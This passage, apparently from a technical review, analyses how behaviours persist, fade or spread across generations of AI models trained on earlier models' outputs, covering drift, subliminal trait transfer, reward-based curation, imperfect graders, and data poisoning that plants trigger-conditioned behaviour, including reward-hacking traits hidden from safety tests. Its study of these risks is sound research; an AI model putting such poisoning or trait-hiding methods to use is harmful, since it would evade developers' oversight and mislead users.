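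The 95% figure can mislead anyone concerned with rare behaviours, because this measure of diversity depends mainly on common items. An item with frequency p in the real data appears at least once among m real samples with probability 1 − e^(−mp). If p is 1/10,000, 10,000 real samples have only a 63% chance of including the item, and an item sampled once can still disappear when the next student learns from a new sample. The topic of the real data also matters. Gilestro divided 1,000 items into ten topics and found that real data aimed at one topic preserved about half of its rare items, while the same amount of data spread over all ten topics preserved 7%.

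The effect on a harmful behaviour depends on whether the real data contain it. If they do, each generation brings in mp new copies on average, so a lineage that loses the behaviour can regain it. Adding more of the parent's output doesn't change this number.

If a fraction g of every training set is real data that never show the behaviour, the behaviour's expected frequency falls by that fraction each generation. With g at 10%, the dangerous advice would fall to about 35% of its original rate after ten generations. With only ten clean examples among 30,000, it would fall by only 0.3% in that time. The rule that ten real samples are enough therefore applies to preserving variety and doesn't imply that ten clean samples will remove a harmful habit.

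### How trained networks depart from pure drift

Gilestro also compared the theory with trained networks and found that they departed from it in two opposite ways. Small sequence-generating networks smoothed the frequencies, as mentioned earlier, giving some probability to items they had never seen. They collapsed more slowly than drift predicts but kept producing spurious items. An image-generating network sharpened the frequencies, making common types of image even more common, and collapsed faster than drift predicts.

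The image network learned to draw 30 kinds of handwritten digit (ten digits in three stroke thicknesses). When each new network learned only from its predecessor's drawings, the number of kinds fell from 30 to one within 15 generations. Adding about 10% real digits in each generation preserved all 30. In the basic model, about 5% real data was enough to preserve 95% of the diversity. The experiment tested whether harmless kinds disappeared, not whether a harmful one could spread.

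Gilestro could reproduce both departures by adding one adjustment to the basic model. For sharpening, the adjustment raises each frequency to a power above 1 and rescales the results to add up to 1. With a power of 1.1, a behaviour at 1 in 10,000 falls to about 1 in 25,000 in one generation, before any sampling. For smoothing, the adjustment moves every frequency slightly towards a fixed starting distribution. If that distribution gives the dangerous advice a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the student moves 1% of the way towards it, a behaviour that has disappeared from the training data returns at 1 in 100,000.

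These biases can easily outweigh drift when the training set is large. In the example with 30,000 answers, drift leaves the expected frequency unchanged, while even mild sharpening cuts it by 60% in one generation. Smoothing means a developer can't assume a behaviour has gone for good just because one training set contained no examples of it.

The image experiments by Yoon and colleagues are another reason not to rely on the immigration formula alone. They used 90% real images in every round of training, yet the measured distance from the original images doubled within six rounds. The strongest influence was a setting that controls how closely each image follows its prompt. Yoon and colleagues model its effect as selection because it systematically favours some images over others.

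### Why a fixed number of harmful examples can be enough

Research on data poisoning, in which an attacker adds harmful examples to training data, has also found that the number of examples can matter more than their share. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. About 250 documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, even though the largest were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. They found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests after a trigger.

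Gilestro regards this as the same rule as the one for real data, but the two results have different causes. In the basic model, the inherited sample cancels out because it affects drift and immigration equally. Souly and colleagues measured how many examples a network needs to learn something. A student that only copied overall frequencies would have produced less gibberish as the amount of clean data grew. The trigger probably explains why this didn't happen. Every document with the trigger showed the behaviour, so the behaviour's frequency *given the trigger* was 100%, however much clean data there was.

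A lineage could preserve a rare harmful behaviour in the same way. If dangerous advice appears at random in one answer out of 10,000, clean data dilute it. If it appears whenever a user asks about one obscure drug, and those questions make up one prompt in 10,000, a student may learn to give it every time the drug comes up, even though the advice is equally rare in the training set overall.

Adding clean data can even make a student more likely to pick up its teacher's trait. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) first tested a harmless trait. They told a teacher to answer only in German and had it continue number sequences for a user called Michael. Its 5,000 responses contained no German, and a student trained on them alone never answered in German. They then added 100,000 number sequences that the original model had written without the instruction, for users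 with other names or none. A student trained on the combined data answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael, and to none of the others. Training on the 5,000 examples alone for the same number of steps did not have this effect.

They found a smaller effect with a harmful trait. The harmful training examples showed a model cheating on tasks under a prompt that told it to care only about passing the grading script, and the clean examples showed ordinary answers under an ordinary prompt. When all 970 examples showed cheating, 6.7% of the student's answers to unrelated questions under the cheating prompt were misaligned, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. When only 20% of the examples (about 194) showed cheating, the figure was 15.7%. This second student's rate under the ordinary prompt was 4.5%, so a test that used only that prompt would have missed the problem.

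Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean examples help the student learn which feature the trait goes with. In the German experiment, every example from the German-speaking teacher involved both number sequences and the name Michael. The student could associate the trait with either, and training favours the more prominent feature, the number task, so the trait doesn't appear in ordinary conversation. Clean number sequences without Michael rule out the task, so the student associates the trait with the name.

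They express this in a simple regression model. The fraction of the teacher's trait that the student shows when it sees the trigger is

L = 1/(1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

where n_p is the number of examples from the source with the trait, n_c is the number of clean examples, and q measures how closely the two kinds resemble each other, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the student's resistance to associating the trait with the task and with the trigger. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with n_p = 5,000, L is about 3% when there are no clean examples. Adding 100,000 closely matching ones raises it to 76%. If the clean examples are unrelated (q = 0), it stays at 3% however many there are.

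The experiments broadly support this dependence on similarity. When the researchers replaced the clean answers in the cheating experiment with mathematics word problems, the misalignment rate was 6.0%, no higher than without clean data. The effect also needed a distinguishing trigger and enough examples with the trait, about 500 in one version of the German experiment. Apart from a small image classifier, the study used two small language models and data the researchers designed for the purpose, so it doesn't establish how often the effect occurs in ordinary training.

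Adding clean data often has no effect on the transfer of a behaviour or reduces it. Clarke and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on hidden transfer of traits, where taking 25% of the data from an unbiased teacher nearly eliminated the transfer. But their own results undermine the assumption that how often a student shows a behaviour depends only on the number of examples of it and the size of the training set. They suggest that the other data could also shape a student's behaviour by accident when a developer distils several specialised models into one. If only the medical model has a harmful habit, the other models' answers could teach the student to show that habit only on medical questions.

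## Inheritance that strengthens, weakens or hides a behaviour

The drift formulas assume that a student gives each kind of answer as often as its training data contain it, apart from sampling error, but real students generalise from their data. If a teacher gives dangerous advice in 1% of its answers, its students might give it in 0.9% or 1.1% on average, or only in response to certain prompts. A systematic change between parent and child is called a transmission bias, and it appears in the second term of the Price equation. It can make a behaviour spread or disappear even if nobody filters the data, rewards particular answers or chooses between models.

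### Chains of learners and the pull of the prior

Much of the theory comes from research on how languages change. In iterated learning, one learner observes some data, forms a hypothesis about what produced them, and generates new data for the next learner in a chain. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) worked out where such chains end up if every learner follows Bayes' rule. Each learner starts with a prior, P(h), the probability it gives to each hypothesis h before seeing data. After seeing data d, it gives h a posterior probability, P(h|d), proportional to P(d|h)P(h), where P(d|h) is the probability that h would produce those data. It then picks one hypothesis at random according to the posterior probabilities.

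As a chain of such learners grows, the chance that the last one holds a given hypothesis approaches that hypothesis's prior probability, whatever the first learner believed. Every learner applies the prior, while the first learner's data enter the chain only once. Suppose the parent's hypothesis already follows the prior. The chance that the parent holds hypothesis h and produces data d is then P(h)P(d|h). By Bayes' rule this equals P(d)P(h|d), which is also the chance that the child sees d and picks h, so the child's hypothesis follows the prior too. Standard results show that a chain approaches this stable distribution from any starting point, as long as every hypothesis can eventually lead to every other.

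Griffiths and Kalish suggest thinking of the prior as the amount of evidence a learner would need before adopting a hypothesis. The prior covers everything that makes a hypothesis easier or harder to learn, which for an AI student would include its starting weights and the training method.

Their simplest example has two languages, which could stand for the presence and absence of a harmful habit. Suppose that the child of a model with the habit fails to pick it up 10% of the time, and that the child of a clean model develops it 0.1% of the time. The long-run share of lineages with the habit is 0.001/(0.001 + 0.1), or about 1%, and the distance from that value is multiplied by 1 − 0.1 − 0.001 = 0.899 each generation. If 1,000 lineages all started with the habit, about 350 would have it after ten generations and 15 after 50. The number would then settle at around ten, though which lineages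 had the habit would keep changing as some lost it and others developed it.

### The prior as recurrent mutation

The equivalence between Bayesian learning and Wright-Fisher drift, which Reali and Griffiths demonstrated in *Words as alleles*, concerns learners that estimate how often each variant occurs. An earlier paper, Reali and Griffiths (2009), *The evolution of frequency distributions*, specifies the kind of learner for which it holds. Suppose a learner sees a behaviour in x out of N answers, and its prior expects a frequency of p₀ and carries as much weight as α answers. Its best estimate of the frequency is

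(x + αp₀)/(N + α) = (1 − m)(x/N) + m·p₀, where m = α/(N + α)

Each answer from such a learner is in effect a copy of a random training answer with probability 1 − m, and a fresh draw from the prior with probability m. This is the Wright-Fisher process with mutation, in which a small fraction of offspring change type at random. The smoothing that Gilestro observed in small networks has the same form. The learner matches the Wright-Fisher process only if it uses this single estimate. A learner that instead picks its estimate at random from the posterior converges to the prior, as Griffiths and Kalish proved.

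In the earlier example of smoothing, dangerous advice that had disappeared from the training data returned at a rate of 1 in 100,000 answers. With 30,000 training answers, that rate corresponds to a prior that expects the advice in 1 of every 1,000 answers and has the weight of 300 answers, so m is about 1%. The next training set then has about a 26% chance of containing the advice again. If instead every training answer is dangerous, about 1% of the next student's answers are safe, so its successor's training set contains around 300 safe examples. Because neither loss nor fixation is permanent, the chance of eventual fixation under pure drift, k/M, is no longer the relevant measure, and the analysis should use the share of time a lineage spends at each frequency.

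In Reali and Griffiths's version of the model, the prior favours neither of two variants. If the prior has less weight than about one answer, the long-run distribution is U-shaped, so a lineage spends most of its time near loss or fixation and occasionally switches between them. A heavier prior keeps the frequency nearer the middle. In the dangerous-advice example, the long-run average is the prior's 1 in 1,000. The descendants of a teacher that started at 1 in 10,000 would therefore give the advice more often, on average, than the teacher did, and half of the increase would occur in the first 70 generations.

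A small bias can be hard to detect in a single step. Reali and Griffiths also ran experiments in which people learned names for objects from the previous participant's answers. One generation's responses showed no tendency to settle on a single name, but the tendency became very clear after a few generations. Similarly, a developer who compares one student model with its teacher could miss a bias that would greatly change behaviour over a longer lineage.

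These results assume that all learners have the same prior, which is a reasonable approximation when every student starts from the same base model. When each child starts from its parent's weights, it inherits the parent's tendencies as well as the parent's data, so the prior can change down the lineage.

### How a trait passes through unrelated data

Subliminal learning is an extreme case of a student model picking up more than its data visibly contain. The best-known example is a preference for owls that passed from teacher to student through number sequences. Cloud and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) filtered out answers in the wrong format, which removed 23% to 38% of the data in their number experiments, and trained the student on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student never saw the instruction that gave the teacher its trait. In these experiments, the trait passed on only if the teacher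 and student shared a base model or had closely matched behaviour.

A simplified calculation shows why the starting weights matter. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the base model's by a small change Δ. On any prompt, the teacher's output then differs from the base's by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of the base's output responses to small weight changes. If a student starts from the same base and takes one small step to reduce the squared difference from the teacher's output, its weights move in the direction JᵀJΔ. The dot product of this direction with Δ is |JΔ|², which is never negative, so a small step of imitating the teacher on numbers can't move the student's weights away from the teacher's. Cloud and colleagues proved a related result about the teacher's training objective. The calculation needs the same J for both models, so it doesn't apply to a student with different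 starting weights. It also doesn't show that the movement will be large enough to affect the student's answers about owls.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers induced a trait in teacher models with a steering vector, a fixed direction added to a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing text). The students of these teachers always learned the vector, even when their answers didn't show the trait.

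Subliminal learning usually requires a lot of data. Most demonstrations use tens of thousands of examples, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026). The student may also acquire a different trait from the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), which included 30 colour preferences, found that teachers passed on related traits in clusters. Students moved towards a group of similar traits early in training, and the differences between those traits emerged later. If harmful traits transfer the same way, a test for the teacher's exact trait could miss a related one in the student.

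### Whether the effect depends on low-rank training

Most experiments on open models have used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning. LoRA freezes a model's original weight matrices and adds a correction to each one, the product BA of two thin matrices. The rank of this correction limits the number of independent directions in which training can change the matrix, a limit that full fine-tuning doesn't have.

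Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trained students on 10,000 number sequences at many LoRA ranks. The teacher's preference transferred most strongly at intermediate ranks, peaking at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, and did not transfer under full fine-tuning. They concluded that the effect is a fragile by-product of a particular training method. A student can match the teacher's numbers by learning which digits are common or by acquiring the preference that produced them, and they think LoRA at some ranks causes the student to acquire the preference.

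*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) partly supports this conclusion. It used about 25,800 examples and tuned the learning rate separately at each rank. Transfer fell steadily as rank rose from 1 to 256, so an unsuitable learning rate may explain the weak transfer at low ranks in the earlier study. Full fine-tuning again failed to pass on the preference with this amount of data.

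*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) is evidence against a purely low-rank effect. Training on 100,000 number sequences made the answer that matched the teacher's trait about 48 times as probable at rank 8 and about 31 times as probable at rank 256. Even after full fine-tuning, students of a cat-loving teacher generated cats more often than the original model did. The studies on each side measured different things in different models, but on present evidence low-rank training strengthens the effect and isn't always necessary for it. Developers should therefore not assume that full fine-tuning on a large dataset is safe. Nief and colleagues also point out that low-rank training is common in commercial fine-tuning services.

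Transfer between different base models is less reliable. Cloud and colleagues mostly failed to transfer traits between them using number sequences. Aden-Ali and colleagues have since found that ordinary language can carry a trait between different architectures, and they suggest that numbers failed because different models represent them differently. Their explanation would fit motivated reasoning, which passed to student models from three families through written answers.

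### Ten generations of an owl preference

These studies all stopped after one student. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) extended the owl experiment to ten generations. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 90 examples each, all naming the owl. Each of these teachers then answered 30,000 requests to continue a list of numbers, and a filter kept only answers containing nothing but digits, spaces and punctuation. A fresh copy of the original model learned from the remaining answers and then generated the numbers for the next generation, so only the first teachers trained on text about owls.

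Every model received 20 prompts to choose an animal. Each model in the lineages answered each prompt three times, and the original model answered each one 15 times. The table combines the three lineages.

| Model | Answers naming the owl |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0 of 300 |
| Teachers | 180 of 180 (100%) |
| Generation 1 | 100 of 180 (55.6%) |
| Generation 10 | 38 of 180 (21.1%) |

The three lineages ended close together, at 20%, 18% and 25%. A human rater agreed with the keyword count on all 340 audited answers, so the count was a good measure of the preference. The trait was harmless, so the result doesn't show that a harmful one would last as long.

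A fourth lineage failed at the first step. Its teacher named the owl in every test answer, like the other three teachers, but it answered the requests for numbers mostly in text. Only 444 of its 30,000 answers passed the filter, and the first student named the owl in 2 of 60 answers, about the same rate as the original model on that set of prompts. To test whether the shortage of data was responsible, Vo and colleagues cut a successful teacher's data to 444 examples, and expression in its students fell from 37% to 4%.

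The researchers had trained eight teachers that differed only in their random seed, and the share of each teacher's number answers that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. They fixed the seed for one of the three successful lineages in advance and chose the other two because a high share of their teachers' answers passed the filter. The decay figures therefore describe these three lineages and don't estimate what would happen to a randomly chosen teacher. The sample also favours teachers whose trait stayed out of their number answers.

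A more pervasive trait was not necessarily easier to inherit. In two variants with larger adapters, the teachers mentioned owls in 83% and 72% of a sample of number answers. The filter removed most of their data, and their students almost never named the owl. A harmful behaviour that appeared everywhere might die out for the same reason, while one that did not appear in the teacher's routine work would pass the filter.

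### When the behaviour is present but not expressed

The students' preference for owls depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before a user's question. All the students had trained with Qwen's default prompt, which gives the model's name and developer. When Vo and colleagues replaced it with an empty prompt, the tenth-generation students named the owl in none of 180 answers. With a prompt that called the model ChatGPT, they named the owl in three.

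Nief and colleagues had found the same dependence in single students. In one experiment, a student named the wolf in 50% of its answers under the prompt used in training, but in only 13% under an empty prompt, compared with 9% for the original model. When they switched off the adapter at the word "Qwen" in the prompt and left it on everywhere else, little of a student's acquired preference remained. The name apparently acted as an unintended trigger.

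To test whether the owl preference had really gone, Vo and colleagues built an activation probe from the average difference between the teachers' activations and the original model's, then measured how far each student had moved in that direction. For each lineage they used only the other two lineages' teachers, so that a student's score didn't depend on its own ancestor. Under the default prompt, the tenth-generation students still had about 58% of the teachers' shift at the layer they used for most comparisons. Under the empty prompt, the students' shift was about 30% as large as under the default prompt, but it was positive on all 20 test prompts in all three lineages.

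A positive reading isn't enough to show that a trait is present. The lineage that had lost its owl preference also gave positive readings under the default prompt, at 15% to 18% of its teacher's shift. Vo and colleagues therefore took the difference between each tenth-generation student and the original model, and added it to the original model's activations as it generated text. At the strongest reported dose, 19% of the original model's answers under the empty prompt named the owl, while none of the students' answers under that prompt did. The same procedure produced no answers naming the owl when used with the lineage that had lost the preference, or with a lineage whose first parent had no owl preference.

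This is good evidence that the students still carried something capable of producing the behaviour. It doesn't establish that the behaviour would return in ordinary use, and nobody has yet tested whether a student that doesn't show it could pass it on. The zero result is also somewhat uncertain, because the audit checked only 15 of the answers given under the empty prompt. With a harmful trait, however, the practical problem would be serious, because a safety test under the wrong system prompt could classify a carrier as clean. The probe that detected the owl preference requires access to the teachers, which a developer investigating an unknown trait might not have.

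### Chains that train on the behaviour itself

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, studied traits that appeared openly in the training data. "Idempotent" means that repeating an operation changes nothing further. They used seven traits:

- misalignment, based on examples of risky financial advice
- sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user
- misanthropy
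- hopelessness
- bliss, a mystical and effusive tone
- superstitious optimism, which they call "lucky"
- pessimism about the shares of the chip company NVIDIA.

The first two are clearly harmful, and misanthropy and hopelessness could be, while the others serve mainly as stand-ins.

They trained a first model on a small number of examples of a trait, sampled its answers to everyday requests for advice, and trained the next model on those answers. Each new model started from the original weights. Another language model scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100. They counted a run as amplification if, in the fourth cycle or later, the score was at least 15 points higher than the first model's.

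Traits mostly weakened or held steady when the models trained on question-and-answer data. With 250 or 1,000 new answers per cycle, the bliss score stayed roughly constant, in some runs for 20 cycles. The exceptions occurred with very small samples. The lucky trait grew when the first model had learned from 24 examples and each later model from 30 or 40. But when the first model had learned from 26, the trait almost vanished by the sixth cycle.

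Training on free-form documents gave a similar result. Amplification occurred in 12 of 270 runs, or about 4%. Five of the 12 involved bliss, five involved NVIDIA pessimism, and two involved misalignment. In the clearest cases of bliss and misalignment, the trait grew with 30 documents per cycle but weakened or held steady with 50.

This pattern looks more like luck in small samples than a steady upward bias, and attempts to repeat the question-and-answer cases support this. When Roe and colleagues kept the original first model and changed only the later random seeds, the trait grew again in 43 of 170 runs. When they retrained the first model as well, it grew in one of 170, partly because there were so few training examples that many of the retrained models didn't have the trait to begin with.

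Strong amplification usually damaged the model. Models amplified most towards luckiness answered mostly in emojis, and those amplified most towards hopelessness repeated the same apology. Developers would notice such a model and probably discard it. Sycophancy was a worrying exception. Models amplified towards it became repetitive, but they still wrote fluently while praising users for plans such as stopping their medication.

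### Preference training from the latest weights

Roe and colleagues found much more reliable amplification with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. The preferred responses came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model, as if users always liked the newest version better. Each cycle continued training from the latest weights.

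The lucky trait grew under most settings. Bliss increased strongly, misanthropy moderately and misalignment only minimally, so the evidence of growth is weakest for one of the most harmful traits. Coherence scores usually stayed high, although sentences became much shorter. Continued preference training is therefore the most concerning of the methods tested, because it can change a model considerably while the model still appears to work.

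When each cycle restarted from the original weights, the growth mostly disappeared, because a restart discards the accumulated change in the weights and the student must relearn the trait from one generation's data. Without a restart, each cycle moves the weights further in the same direction. Even with restarts, one combination of a constant learning rate and a large dataset produced an increase, but it stopped after the second cycle.

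Roe and colleagues found no significant amplification when they continued from the latest weights with document training, so keeping the weights isn't enough by itself. Imitation does not reward a model for going beyond its parent, whereas training it to prefer the newer responses over the older ones rewards a further move in the same direction. Preference training is therefore partly a form of selection, but its effect lasts only if the child keeps the parent's weights. Roe and colleagues suggest limiting how many consecutive cycles are run without a restart. Their models and datasets were small, so it is uncertain how well this would work in the much larger training runs of leading developers.

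### When a steady bias outweighs sampling noise

Even a modest transmission bias can quickly make the neutral formulas misleading. Suppose each student shows a behaviour c times as often as it appears in the training data, where c, the retention factor, is constant. After t generations, the expected frequency is the starting frequency multiplied by cᵗ. The table assumes that 1% of answers show the behaviour at the start and that each generation trains on 30,000 answers.

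| Generations | c = 0.95 | c = 1 | c = 1.05 | Typical random deviation when c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95% | 1% | 1.05% | 0.06 points |
| 10 | 0.60% | 1% | 1.63% | 0.18 points |
| 50 | 0.08% | 1% | 11.5% | 0.41 points |

If the training set contains 300 copies of the behaviour, a 5% bias per generation is about as large as the sampling noise in one generation. After ten generations, the bias has changed the frequency by two to four times as much as drift typically would. This is because the effect of the bias at first grows roughly in proportion to the number of generations, while the effect of drift grows only with the square root of that number. For a bias of b per generation and k copies in the training set, the two effects are equal after about 1/(b²k) generations, which is little more than one generation in this example.

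Luck matters for longer when a behaviour is very rare. Starting from three copies, a behaviour with a retention factor of 0.9 has a 77% chance of disappearing within ten generations, compared with 60% for a neutral one. After 100 generations, the neutral behaviour survives in about 6% of lineages, and the behaviour with a factor of 0.9 survives in fewer than one in 10,000. With a factor of 1.1, the behaviour has a 44% chance of escaping early loss, and it could then spread to most answers in about 100 generations, compared with about 60,000 under neutral drift.

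While a behaviour is rare, a constant retention factor c has the same effect as a relative fitness of r = c in the formulas for selection. The two differ near fixation. Once every answer shows the behaviour, selection has no further effect, but a retention factor of 0.9 would still make the next student omit the behaviour from 10% of its answers.

Vo and colleagues' lineages depart from the neutral model more fundamentally, because their training data contained no mention of owls and a student that copied the frequencies in its data would never have mentioned one. Comparing each student's behaviour with its parent's instead gives an average retention factor of about 0.90 per step between generations one and ten.

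However, a constant factor doesn't describe these lineages well. The first step removed nearly half of the expression. Each later step multiplied what remained by an average of 0.86 up to generation five, and by 0.93 from then to generation ten. If the rate of 0.86 had continued, the students would have named the owl in about 14% of answers by generation ten, but they named it in 21%. The probe reading also fell more slowly over time. Vo and colleagues fitted a curve to it in which each doubling of the number of generations removes only about 7% of the remaining shift.

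Ten data points from three lineages, two of them specially selected, are too few to determine whether the behaviour will eventually disappear or level off above zero. A curve that levels off at 23% fits the behavioural data slightly better than one that falls by 9% per generation. By generation 30, the falling curve would be at about 3%, while the other would still be at 23%.

If expression levels off well above zero, the learners' prior alone would be hard pressed to explain it. In the simple model with recurrent mutation, a lineage settles at the frequency that the learners' prior favours. That frequency would be near zero here, because the original Qwen model never named the owl in 300 answers. Something in the number sequences would therefore have to keep renewing the preference, even though every student starts from a model without it.

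## Selection by rewards and curation during training

Developers usually train a new model only on the parent's answers that users, a filter or an automated grader rated highest, or they use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more probable. Reward then acts as fitness among a model's possible responses. A rare behaviour that earns higher reward can become common within a few dozen rounds, even if drift alone would almost certainly eliminate it.

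### Keeping the best of many outputs

The image generator Midjourney shows four pictures for each prompt, and users pick one to enlarge. Many of the enlarged pictures have ended up in a public dataset. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens when one model after another is trained on data selected this way.

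In their model, a user sees K outputs and picks one, with probabilities proportional to e^R, where R is an output's reward. If output x has share p(x), an average of K·p(x) of the outputs on show are x. The share of x among the picks is therefore

p_new(x) = p(x) × average of [K e^(R(x)) / (e^(R(x)) + sum of e^R over the other K − 1 outputs)]

The factor in brackets rises with the reward of x and can never exceed K. When K is large, the sum is close to K times the average of e^R over everything the model produces, and the factor becomes

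e^(R(x)) / (average of e^R)

Suppose that dangerous advice has a reward 0.5 higher than other answers, perhaps because it sounds more confident. Each round then multiplies the ratio of dangerous to other answers by e^0.5, or about 1.65. This is the Wright-Fisher selection rule with a relative fitness of 1.65. Starting from 1 in 10,000, the advice reaches half of all answers after ln(9,999)/0.5 ≈ 18 rounds, and 99.7% after 30. With fewer outputs to choose from, selection is weaker:

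| Outputs to choose from | Growth per round while rare | Rounds to reach one half |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.24 | 41 |
| 4 | 1.42 | 26 |
| Very many | 1.65 | 18 |

These figures do not include the effect of chance. A training set of 30,000 answers would start with about three copies of the advice. At a relative fitness of 1.65, the branching calculation behind Haldane's rule gives each copy's line a one in three chance of dying out, so the chance of losing all three is about 4%. Under drift alone, the advice would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever taking over.

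Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average of e^R, where R is the reward, rises each round by an amount that depends on its variance. This increase is the selection term of the Price equation. If the process continues indefinitely, only the outputs with the highest reward remain, in their original relative proportions. They also showed that, with a large pool, t rounds of this retraining give the same result as reinforcement learning from human feedback with a penalty of weight 1/t for departing from the original model. Users who share their favourite outputs can therefore train future models without anyone intending it.

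Their experiments used harmless image classes. In each round, a generator made 50,000 small pictures and learned from the 2,500 selected. When the reward was a classifier's confidence that a picture showed an aeroplane, aeroplanes took over within ten rounds. More worryingly, the ten classes also became increasingly unequal when the reward was the classifier's confidence in any class at all, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. A harmful behaviour could likewise spread if it tends to accompany something that users or graders like.

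Reference data, meaning real data or outputs of the original model, can stop this growth. Suppose dangerous advice makes up 1 in 10,000 of the reference data. If reference data supply 10% of each training set, the advice still rises to about 75% of answers in the large-pool example. If they supply half, each round multiplies the rare advice by only 0.5 × 1.65 = 0.82, and it levels off at about 3 in 10,000. The multiplier falls below 1 once reference data supply more than about 39% of each training set. Ferbach and colleagues proved that, whatever the size of the reward, the model stays within a fixed distance of the reference data if curated outputs make up less than 1/K of each training set, because selection can multiply a share by at most K.

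### Two parties with different preferences

A developer usually filters a model's outputs before the public sees them, and the public then decides which ones to share. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Game*, modelled this as two selectors acting in turn, and found three possible long-run outcomes:

- If both like the same outputs best, everything else disappears exponentially fast.
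- If their favourites overlap, only the overlap remains.
- If their favourites have nothing in common, the developer decides which outputs remain possible, and the public's preferences decide among those.

They also proved that when the two parties have different favourites, no process of this type can at once preserve both parties' distinctive favourites, give both parties equal influence, and reach the same result from every starting point. Whether a rare behaviour spreads or dies out may therefore depend on how common it was at the start, as well as on who likes it.

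The developer's priority depends on how the loop is set up. In the paper's idealised version, each new model matches the developer's selection exactly, while the public's choices enter through a growing dataset. If both filters instead acted in full on every training set, each choosing from a large pool, their effects would multiply to e^(R_developer + R_public) in either order, and the output with the highest combined reward would come to dominate. If the public's filter gave dangerous advice an advantage of 0.5 and the developer's gave it a disadvantage of 0.3, the advice would still reach half of all answers in about 46 rounds. If the developer's filter gave it a disadvantage of 0.6, the advice would decline by about 10% per round.

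Several selectors can also each choose part of the data at the same time. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, studied the case where a company pays malicious users to pick bad outputs on a rival's platform. They proved that a model still converges on what ordinary users want if the malicious users' rewards correlate positively with those of ordinary users, but that this guarantee fails if the correlation is negative. Adding real data was not enough to restore the guarantee.

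A small minority of users can keep a behaviour from dying out. Suppose most users give dangerous advice a reward of −0.5 relative to other answers, while a fraction φ give it +2. With a large pool, the advice spreads when rare if (1 − φ)e^(−0.5) + φe² is greater than 1, which happens once φ exceeds about 6%. If 10% of users favour the advice, it settles at about 11% of answers in the long run. It doesn't spread further because those users gain little from their strong preference once the advice is easy to find.

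### Preferences that change with exposure

All of these results assume constant rewards. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models users who gradually come to like what they see most often. An output's reward depends on how well its features match the users' current preferences, which move part of the way towards the model's average output after each round.

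If users come to prefer the outputs they see often, an output's fitness depends on how common it is. When all the training data come from users' choices, any single output can end up as the only one left. This is certain to happen if the output's initial share is large enough and users' preferences are already close to it. A rare harmful behaviour therefore finds it harder to spread, because users have mostly seen other things. But once it is common, users' acquired taste for it makes it harder to remove.

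With enough reference data, the system has a single equilibrium, which it reaches from any starting point, so an early accident has no lasting effect. The mathematical guarantee may require a lot of reference data. Under the sensitivity bound that Wei and colleagues derived, curated outputs would have to make up less than 1% of the training data if users choose with moderate consistency (τ = 1 in their choice rule). This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so less reference data may work in practice. Their experiments with image and news-text generators support the general pattern.

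Riis draws a related distinction in a model of published text, where writers learn which word tends to follow a short run of earlier words and can look several words ahead before choosing. If they publish whatever they generate, the public text eventually contains only patterns that a writer without foresight could reproduce. Longer patterns can survive indefinitely if publication rewards quality, correctness or novelty. Riis proved this for gradual rules that favour better text, not for filters with an abrupt cut-off.

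A selection rule that mirrors the status quo does not systematically make a harmful behaviour more or less common. A rule that rewards quality does, and the direction depends on how quality is judged. Riis points out that success in code and proofs can be tested objectively, whereas selecting open-ended prose may reinforce whatever readers and editors already favour.

### Reinforcement learning with an imperfect grader

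Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning for language models, compares each response's score with the average score of responses to the same prompt. The scores often come from software tests or another language model, and some scores are wrong.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, showed that in a simplified model the direction of selection depends on one number:

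J = (share of good responses that the grader rewards) − (share of bad responses that it rewards)

A perfect grader has J = 1, and one that flips a coin has J = 0. If p is the probability of a bad response, η the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards, then on average

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

Let J be the share of good answers a grader rewards minus the share of bad answers it rewards. Bad answers die out when J is positive, keep the same share when it is 0, and take over when it is negative. A grader that rewards 80% of good answers and 79% of bad ones barely distinguishes between them, but the bad answers still die out. If the two rates are swapped, the bad answers eventually take over.

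A grader can have a high J for one purpose and a negative J for another. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes test environments in which an automated scorer checks only whether an AI agent finished its task. If harmful and harmless methods succeed equally often, the scorer has J = 0 with respect to harm. If the harmful shortcut works more often, J is negative, even though the scorer measures task completion perfectly.

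Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 10,239 Python problems. They deliberately corrupted the test results and ran each setting five times, with eight responses per problem. A bad response was incorrect code, not harmful behaviour. The model initially solved about 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on the first attempt.

| J | Wrong solutions rewarded | Correct solutions rejected | Accuracy after training |
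|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |
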